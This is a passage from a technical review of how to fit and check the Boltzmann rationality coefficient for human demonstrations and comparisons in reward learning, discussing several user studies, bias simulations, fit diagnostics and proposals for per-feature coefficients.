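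The test on comparisons included only seven people, so it could have missed a benefit from fitting β. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average gain is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Near-perfect answers also make β hard to fit. Someone with a 95% chance of answering each comparison correctly will get twenty out of twenty 36% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite. Ghosal and colleagues do not say how they handled such cases.

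The study cannot show that comparisons are more reliable than demonstrations in general, because the researchers built a hard interface for demonstrations and an easy one for comparisons. That was a sensible way to test whether calibration can detect a difference in reliability. Demonstrations also always came first, so participants had more experience of the task when they made comparisons, although fatigue from the 25 demonstrations could have made their comparisons less reliable.

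The coefficient for demonstrations probably reflects reaction time as much as judgement, as it would for the drivers who turn late in the steering example. At six steps per second, a quarter-second delay lasts one and a half steps.

The comparison with a β of 1 also does not show how much of the gain comes from calibrating β for each person. A single lower β for everyone's demonstrations might have done just as well, and the simulations suggest that lowering the default would be fairly safe. Testing this would require a third condition that uses the average β of the other six participants. If each person's fitted β did no better than that average, a designer could calibrate an interface once instead of for each new user.

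Most importantly, Ghosal and colleagues do not list any of the coefficients they fitted to people. They also do not state the scale of the tile rewards on participants' screens. If the reward vector had length one, as in the simulations, the tile rewards would have been tiny beside the 250-point goal. If the screen showed larger numbers, a β of 1 per displayed point would imply much more careful choices than a β of 1 does in the simulations. The default β of 1 might then have been a very weak baseline, unless the researchers rescaled the rewards before fitting.

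The goal bonus could also dominate the fit. Under the matching condition, the estimate depends on the total points earned, so missing the goal once lowers the estimate about as much as fifty 5-point errors. Two participants who choose colours equally well could get very different coefficients if one of them runs out of time in a single demonstration.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that, for these seven people, coefficients fitted under some rewards were useful under another reward in the same session and on the same interface. The benefit was clearest when the system had to choose between a reliable and an unreliable source of feedback.

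### Human coefficients in later studies

A limited search of work up to October 2026 found few later studies with a similar design, and none that lists coefficients fitted to people under a stated reward.

The delivery-game study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues comes closest. They searched over scalings of the stated reward, which amounts to a coarse fit of β per point. But they fitted one value to each group of participants, not to each person, and they plot how well every scaling fits without listing the best ones.

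An appendix describes the scalings they tried as 25 values spaced between about −1 and 1, with twelve positive, twelve negative and one zero. But the formula it gives starts at 0.01 and multiplies by 1.236 eleven times, so it reaches only 0.10. At that value, a person would choose the better of two paths 3 points apart just 58% of the time. If every gap were 5 points, the 75.4% agreement of the group trained on regret would imply a β of about 0.22, more than twice the largest value the formula produces. This check is rough because the real gaps varied, and some were close to 50 points. If the formula is correct, though, some of the best-fitting scalings may just be the largest ones tried.

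The table sets out the coefficients in these two studies beside their reward scales.

| Study | Whose choices | Reward scale | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues, main test with several kinds of feedback | Simulated people | Four tile rewards whose squares add up to 1 | 0.1, 1 and 10, set in advance |
| Ghosal and colleagues, user study | 7 people | 250 points for the goal; scale of tile rewards not stated | Fitted for each person; values not listed |
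| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Groups of 9 to 43 people | In the delivery game, −1 or −2 per move, 1 for a coin, 50 either way at the end | Best of 25 scalings for each group; values not listed |

A researcher planning a new calibration therefore cannot take a typical human β from either study. A pilot with a wide range of reward gaps is a safer starting point.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) uses recordings of people recruited online, on tasks whose rewards the experimenters know but do not give to the learning algorithms. It suggests giving each person a separate β in the standard Boltzmann model, as a fairer baseline for its own method. Because the algorithm would have to learn the reward and β together, each β would depend on the scale of the learned reward. The same recordings could be used for calibration by refitting β with the true reward held fixed, as long as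 the participants knew that reward and were pursuing it.

Research in 2026 has moved towards more fine-grained coefficients, usually without measuring them under a stated reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces β with a rationality vector, with a separate number for each reward feature. It uses one vector for a person's first demonstrations and another for those given after the robot directs their attention to particular features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons, and its robot sets the vector before each question based on which features it predicts the person will consider.

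These vectors encode assumptions about attention. A calibration could test those assumptions by telling people a reward with several features, directing their attention to some of the features, and fitting a separate coefficient for each feature. Varying one feature at a time across choices would show whether the instruction raises the coefficients for the features it emphasizes and whether it lowers the others.

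Work on combining several kinds of feedback still relies heavily on simulated people. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, generates demonstrations and comparisons with separate coefficients that the researchers control. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz et al., 2023) says that studies of how people give different kinds of feedback had been limited. The two studies it describes had 20 and 27 participants and looked at how people interact with a robot and which questions a system should ask. The paper also discusses calibrating estimates of feedback quality against a known reward.

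Two years later, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback and encouraged others to run human studies to find appropriate noise levels. The paper's notation could mislead anyone who does so, because it uses β in two opposite ways. In the formulas for simulated noise, β multiplies the spread of the random errors, so a larger β means a less reliable person, whereas in the formula for comparisons, β is the rationality coefficient and a larger value means a more reliable one.

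## When one coefficient fits badly or does not carry over

If a person's choices do not follow the Boltzmann formula, that person has no true β. The estimate then depends on which questions the experimenter asked, and it may poorly predict the same person's choices elsewhere.

### The closest fit

Suppose a participant picks the better of two paths 80% of the time, however large the reward gap. No β produces this behaviour, because the formula makes errors rarer as the gap grows. As answers accumulate, the estimate still settles on a definite number. It is the β whose predictions are closest to the participant's behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person chooses option c with probability P(c) and the model predicts Q(c), the divergence is

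D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human choice probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. With many answers to the same question, the average log-likelihood approaches Σ P(c) log Q(c), which equals Σ P(c) log P(c) minus the divergence. Only the divergence depends on β, so the β that maximises the likelihood also minimises the divergence, averaged over the questions in the task.

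For the participant who is always 80% accurate, the closest β depends heavily on the gaps:

| Gaps in the task (equal numbers of each) | Closest β | Predicted accuracy at gap 1 | Predicted accuracy at the larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point only | 1.39 | 80% | – |
| 1 and 4 points | 0.43 | 61% | 85% |
| 1 and 10 points | 0.16 | 54% | 83% |

If a person is Boltzmann-rational, the choice of questions affects only the precision of the estimate. Here it changes the estimate itself by a factor of nearly nine, and more data would not fix this. A thousand answers at gaps of 1 and 4 points would give an estimate of 0.43 with a standard error of about 0.03, but the same person's estimate on the task with gaps of 1 and 10 would be 0.16.

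The divergence weights each option by how often the person chooses it, so it is large when the model gives a tiny probability to an option the person does choose. Choices with large reward gaps therefore dominate the fit when people make errors on them.

No sampling is necessary for simulated people because their probabilities are known. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the divergence for demonstrations exactly by adding up the expected log ratio of the two probabilities at each move, then searched for the β that minimized the total.

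### Checks on the fit

A plot of accuracy against reward gap, with the fitted curve drawn through it, is a good way to check the fit. The participant's total reward cannot be used for this, because the matching condition forces the model to reproduce it. With fifty answers at each of the gaps 1 and 4, the plot would usually reveal the poor fit for the participant above, whose 80% accuracy at gap 1 is almost three standard errors above the predicted 61%.

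| Pattern in the plot | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off below 100% at large gaps | Lapses or a misread rule | Add a lapse rate, and tabulate errors by question type |
| Accuracy keeps rising, but more slowly than the curve | The person's sense of the gap grows more slowly than the gap | Raise the gap to a power below 1 |
| Accuracy is below 50% on one type of question | The person judges by something other than the stated reward | Rescore the options by another rule |
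| Nearly everyone picks the same option when the gap is zero | The reward leaves out something people care about | Compare what the two options look like |

The analyst can also fit β separately at each gap and test whether the values differ. If a single β is right, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the separate fits approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of gaps. The two participants described earlier had the same fitted β of 0.66 but gave different answers. One got six and nine right at the two gaps, and separate fits raise the log-likelihood by only 0.10 (p = 0.66). The other got nine and eight right, and separate fits raise it by 1.82 (p = 0.056). The second result suggests that a single β may not fit that participant, but twenty answers are too few to be sure.

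The same test works with calibration rewards in place of gaps. Five answers under each reward, as in the study by Ghosal and colleagues, are too few to test one person, because even the best comparisons would leave each separate β with a standard error of about 67%. Thirty participants would give 150 answers per reward and reduce the standard error of a typical β to roughly 12%.

A β that will be used under a new reward should predict choices under a reward that was left out of the fit. To test this, the analyst can hold out all the answers given under one calibration reward, fit β to the rest, and calculate the average of −log(probability of the actual answer) on the held-out answers. This average is the cross-entropy loss. On two-option questions, assigning each option a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Even the true β gives a loss of 0.58 on questions that a Boltzmann-rational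 person answers with 73% accuracy. The loss is therefore mainly useful for comparing models on the same answers.

As another check, the analyst can repeat the design of the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, treating the held-out reward as unknown and testing whether the reward-learning system recovers it.

### Simulated people with biases

Ghosal and colleagues also tested how much fitting β helps when people have systematic biases. Their simulated people chose by the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, but used distorted estimates of each move's value. Relative to the true values, these people were not Boltzmann-rational at any positive β.

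- **Short-sightedness (myopia).** The person discounts later rewards too heavily. A discount factor of 0.1 makes a reward one step away count for a tenth as much as an immediate one.
- **Attention to extremes.** The person gives too much weight to the most intense moments. At the strongest setting, they seek only the largest single reward along a path.
- **Optimism or pessimism.** The person exaggerates the probability of good outcomes or of bad ones. The simulation multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescales, so a positive τ makes an optimist.

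For demonstrations, using the fitted β instead of the default of 1 lowered regret for short-sighted people and for those who attended to extremes. It did not help with optimists and pessimists, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero. A system that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

In a further test, the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and attended to extremes, with both biases at half strength:

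| Model of the person | Normalised regret |
|---|---|
| Default β of 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| True model of both biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

The fitted β removed about four-fifths of the avoidable regret. If the ranges are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, and the runs were independent, the gain over the default is about 1.8 standard errors. The difference in regret between the fitted β and the true model is well within the noise. These results are encouraging, but they come from one combination of settings.

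The benefit also depended on the kind of feedback. For short-sighted people, fitting β helped substantially with comparisons, but only when the bias was mild enough for the true model to recover the reward from their answers. With stops, the gain was slight and not significant. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a mistaken belief about how the world works should affect demonstrations, which require planning, but not comparisons of two finished paths. Fitting a coefficient for each kind of feedback could then lead a system to favour the kind that the bias does not affect.

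### Why β was stable for some biases and not others

Ghosal and colleagues calculated the closest β for each of their candidate reward functions to see whether the coefficient carried over between rewards. β varied little for short-sighted demonstrators and considerably more for optimistic ones.

A simple example suggests why. If a person with coefficient β perceives a reward gap of Δ′ where the true gap is Δ, the coefficient fitted to that choice is β × Δ′/Δ. Suppose one path is better than another by the same amount at each of ten steps, and a short-sighted person counts the first step in full and each later step half as much as the one before. They perceive about a fifth of the true gap, whether the difference at each step is 1 point or 5. If their β is 1, the fitted value is therefore about 0.2 in both cases.

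Optimism has no such constant ratio. A gamble that pays 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise is worth 0.5 points, but an optimist with τ = 1 believes it pays out 73% of the time.

| Sure alternative | True advantage of the gamble | Perceived advantage | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.2 | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 points | −0.1 | 0.13 | −1.3 |

The person and the bias are the same in both rows, and only the sure payment differs. A coefficient estimated from the first question would make the system overconfident on the second, where the optimist picks the worse option more than half the time.

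### Why a good and stable fit can still miss the reward

A stable β did not guarantee successful reward learning. At a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β barely changed between rewards, and the divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour was close to zero, but reward learning was still worse with the fitted β than with the true model of the bias. For people who attended to extremes, β was stable at every strength of the bias, so stability could not explain when fitting worked.

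Ghosal and colleagues traced the problem to the other candidate rewards. They compared the biased demonstrator's behaviour with the Boltzmann behaviour that each candidate would produce. Where fitting failed, the candidates' behaviours were all roughly the same distance from the demonstrator's. They were all close to it for very short-sighted demonstrators, and all far from it for extreme optimists and pessimists (τ = ±40). In both cases the demonstrator's behaviour gave almost no evidence for the true reward over any other.

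A participant who chooses between two routes by looking only at the first tile shows how every reward can fit well. The first tiles differ by 0.4 points. The remaining tiles differ by 4 points, and the route with the better first tile is also better on these in half the questions and worse in the rest. With a β of 1 applied to the first-tile difference, the participant picks the route with the better first tile 60% of the time.

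An analyst who scores whole routes will fit a β of about 0.01, and will get the same value under any other stated reward that produces gaps of these sizes. The average divergence is 0.02, and a coin flip would do about as well because this participant's choices are never far from 50:50. At this β, every candidate reward predicts choices close to 50:50, so they all fit about equally well.

Now suppose the reward is unknown, and the system has to decide between the true reward and its exact opposite. After 100 answers, a system using the fitted β will typically put the odds on the true reward at 1.08 to 1. A system that correctly modeled the participant as looking only at the first tile would typically put them at about 2,700 to 1, so using the fitted β discards nearly all the information in the answers.

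A low divergence is reassuring only if a coin-flip model fits much worse. The recovery check described above is better because it directly tests whether the answers identify the right reward.

### When people judge by a different quantity

Careful people can get a low β if the analyst puts the wrong quantity into the formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows this with human choices. Its experiment used the delivery game from the later training study, stated rewards in dollars, and told participants to get the best financial outcome for the van. Participants compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, on one 10-by-10 map.

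The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Exclusions like those in the later study left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The researchers then compared two rules people might follow, summed reward (partial return) and regret.

For each rule, they fitted a scaling of the reward, in effect a β. They used tenfold cross-validation, fitting the scaling to nine-tenths of the answers, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The last column of the table converts the average loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

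| Rule in the formula | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin flip) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The improvement per answer is small, but it adds up to about 90 units of log-likelihood over 1,812 answers. Both models have one fitted parameter, so extra flexibility does not explain the regret model's better fit. However, the answers come from only 50 people, so they are not all independent. The size of the difference also depends on the questions, since the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree.

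Neither loss measures how noisy people are on an absolute scale. For example, participants could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either rule.

A second analysis supports the main result. Among pairs of paths whose summed rewards differed by the same amount (1 or 2 dollars), participants tended to favour the path that left the van in a more promising position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Someone who cared only about summed reward would show no such tendency.

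Scoring choices by the wrong rule can make the fitted β too low. Suppose a participant judges paths by regret with a β of 1 per point. In every question, one path has 2 points less regret than the other, and the participant picks it 88% of the time. That path also has 2 points more summed reward in 60% of the questions and 2 points less in the other 40%. An analyst who scores the paths by summed reward will find that the participant picks the higher-scoring path 58% of the time, and will fit a β of 0.15 per point.

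The participant's choices look almost random overall, but the errors are systematic. On questions where the two rules agree, 88% of choices match summed reward, and a separate fit gives a β of 1. On questions where the rules disagree, 12% match, and the fit gives a β of −1. Sorting questions by whether two plausible rules agree is therefore a powerful check for systematic errors, and it needs no extra data if the design includes both kinds of question.

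Ties are also useful, because if nearly all participants agree on a question that the model treats as a tie, the analyst should change the model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each move loses 1 point. Two paths each lose 2 points, but one heads for the goal and has no regret, while the other wastes its moves and has a regret of 4. A model based on summed reward predicts a 50:50 split at every β, but someone who judges by regret with a β of 1 will choose the better path 98% of the time.

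The same mistake is harder to notice when the reward is unknown. Knox and colleagues show that a system built for choices based on summed reward, but trained on answers based on regret, learns approximately how much each move falls short of the best available one and wrongly treats these shortfalls as rewards. The model may still fit well, because training can adjust the learned values to match the answers. A β of 0.15 from the calibration would then be far too low, since the person's answers depend on the shortfalls with a β of 1.

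### Careful choices from mistaken beliefs

A person can also apply the right decision rule to the wrong facts. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who choose well given what they remember, but whose memories decay. Their example is someone searching for a misplaced phone in places that look irrelevant to an observer. In their simulated task, the person sees an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze.

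Suppose a participant forgets the object in 30% of trials and guesses, but makes no errors when they remember it. They reach the wrong end 15% of the time. With 1 point for the right end and nothing for the wrong one, the fitted β is 1.7 per point. If the experimenter leaves a picture of the object on the screen, the errors disappear and the fitted β becomes infinite. The value of 1.7 reflected the memory demands of the task, so it would not carry over to a task without them.

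Zhu and colleagues estimate how fast the person's memory decays and track what the person currently believes, instead of fitting β alone. In simulation, their method recovered the decay rate from fewer than 100 steps. It requires a model of how memory fails and full knowledge of the environment, and they did not test it on people. Detecting forgetting is useful because the person may only need a reminder, whereas a system that fitted only a low β would trust that person less.

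### Changing the stakes

Even when the formula fits one task well, the coefficient may change with the stakes. If β is constant per dollar, quadrupling all payoffs should raise a person's accuracy from 73% to 98%.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this kind of prediction in *The effects of payoff magnitude and heterogeneity on behavior in 2×2 games with unique mixed strategy equilibria*. Each player in these games had two possible moves and did best by being somewhat unpredictable. They used logit equilibrium, a model in which players follow the Boltzmann formula and allow for the noise in each other's choices. With a fixed coefficient, the model predicts that behaviour will change systematically as the payoffs grow, but the data gave little support to this. A version that let players differ from one another fitted significantly better.

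If behaviour hardly changes when the payoffs grow, the coefficient per dollar must fall. People may be responding to each payoff's size relative to the others on offer rather than to its absolute amount. Games are a harder test than calibration tasks because each player's expected payoff also depends on what the other player does. Still, a β measured at one cent a point may not hold at a dollar a point, even after converting the units.

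The remedy is to calibrate at two or more pay rates that cover the range of later use. Suppose a participant has a β of 1 per point at one cent a point and 1.5 per point at four cents a point. In units of 1/cent, β falls from 1 to 0.375. Because β is not constant in either unit, the analyst should interpolate between the measured values instead of converting one of them to a new pay rate.

### Changing the task

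In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session. They fitted learning models to each task and tested whether a person's parameters in one task predicted those in another. The decision noise parameters, which play the role of β, carried over to some extent. People who chose more noisily in one task tended to do so in the others, and the parameters changed with age in similar ways across tasks. But the agreement was significantly weaker than it could have been given the method's precision. They found no evidence that learning rates, which set how quickly people update their estimates, carried over.

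These participants had to learn what each option was worth, so their decision noise is not the same as a β measured under a stated reward. The result suggests that a calibration can help predict who will be more reliable on a new task, but does not determine the new coefficient.

An experimenter can measure how much a person's β carries over between tasks by having some participants do both. Suppose log β has the same spread in both tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The experimenter should then expect a person whose β is twice the group median in the calibration task to have a β about 1.4 times the median in the new task. The experimenter still has to estimate the new task's median from choices made in that task.

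### Chess moves and a second parameter

Chess provides large numbers of human choices made for a known purpose, along with computer programs that can value each move far more accurately than the players. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth used these values to measure playing strength from the moves in tournament games instead of from the results. Their model has two parameters, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. If the best move has probability p₀ and another move is worse by δ (in units of a pawn), its probability p satisfies

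log p / log p₀ = exp((δ/s)^c).

A smaller s means the player notices smaller differences, and a larger c makes big mistakes rarer. Regan and Haworth fitted both numbers to games by players with different Elo ratings. Stronger players generally had a lower s and a higher c.

The table uses illustrative values, s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, in a position with two moves. Its last column shows the β that would give the same accuracy under the Boltzmann formula.

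| Difference between the moves (pawns) | Better move chosen | Equivalent β (per pawn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 89% | 2.4 |
| 1.6 | 95% | 1.8 |

No single β describes this player. A coefficient of 3.5, fitted at a difference of 0.4 pawns, would predict 99.6% accuracy at a difference of 1.6 pawns. It would therefore predict large blunders about one-fourteenth as often as the player makes them.

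Regan and Haworth also shrink differences in value when one side is already well ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions. These errors may be larger partly because an extra pawn matters little to someone who is already winning. Players were not told to maximise the program's values, which are a stand-in for their chance of winning. Some apparent changes in β may therefore come from the reward scale rather than the players.

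In a calibration task with stated rewards, a simple version of this idea replaces βΔ in the choice formula with (Δ/s)^c. When c is 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/s. The analyst needs at least two different gaps to estimate s and c, and preferably more to check whether the new curve fits.

### Letting β vary by question or feature

Several proposals from 2026 let β vary within a person's answers. The ones discussed here set it by a rule.

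Horter and colleagues calculate each answer's coefficient as

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where the system starts to discount an answer, and k sets how sharply. The researchers chose both constants to separate correct answers from biased ones in a validation set.

They tested the method on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these labels, a language model answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger of two test sets correctly. Training with the varying β raised this to 67.6%, while training with fixed values lowered it to below 2%. Accuracy improved most on the types of bias that the judging model recognised well, and hardly improved on those it could barely recognise.

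These results support using the rule to filter bad labels, but its β does not measure anyone's rationality. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a biased one earns 0, fitting β to the simulated labels gives −1.1, which the rule can never produce.

The rule also makes β depend on which answer the person chose. Suppose the correct answer is worth 2 units more than the other, and the rule sets β to 0.9 if the person chooses the correct answer and 0.1 if they choose the other. The formula gives the correct answer a probability of 86% and the other 45%, which add up to 131%. These coefficients can weight training examples, but they do not form a model of choice that an experimenter could fit by maximum likelihood.

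*Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a separate coefficient βᵢ for each reward feature. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, such as closeness to a laptop, and θᵢ is that feature's weight in the reward. If a feature varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot infers that the person may have neglected it and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Each βᵢ is then set to one of two values, high or low, which the researchers tuned on simulated feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* also sets its coefficients by rule.

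In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, participants knew all four aims, such as keeping a mug upright and staying away from a laptop. Their demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature, but made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or showed its current behaviour (−0.016). The explanations and the weighting were useful together, but the study did not estimate any participant's βᵢ. Because the aims had no specified point values, the demonstrations could reveal only the products βᵢθᵢ.

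If the reward weights are stated, an experimenter could measure these coefficients by logistic regression. Suppose the reward is 2 points per red tile and 1 per blue tile, and each extra red tile raises the log-odds of choosing a path by 1.0, while each extra blue tile raises them by 0.9. Dividing by the stated weights gives a β of 0.5 per point for red and 0.9 for blue. The participant may have attended less to red tiles, or may have decided that they were worth little more than blue ones. The experimenter cannot tell which from choices alone, and would have to vary attention directly, for instance by hiding the red tiles until the participant clicks on them.

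A β that varies by question is easier to measure, as long as the analyst models it using something known before the person answers, such as the number of objects on the screen or a time limit. A suitable model is log β = a + bx, where x is that property. If the better path is always worth 2 points more, and participants choose it 90% of the time on uncluttered screens and 70% on cluttered ones, β falls from 1.10 to 0.42 per point. The extra parameter, b, is worth keeping only if it improves predictions for people and rewards left out of the fit.
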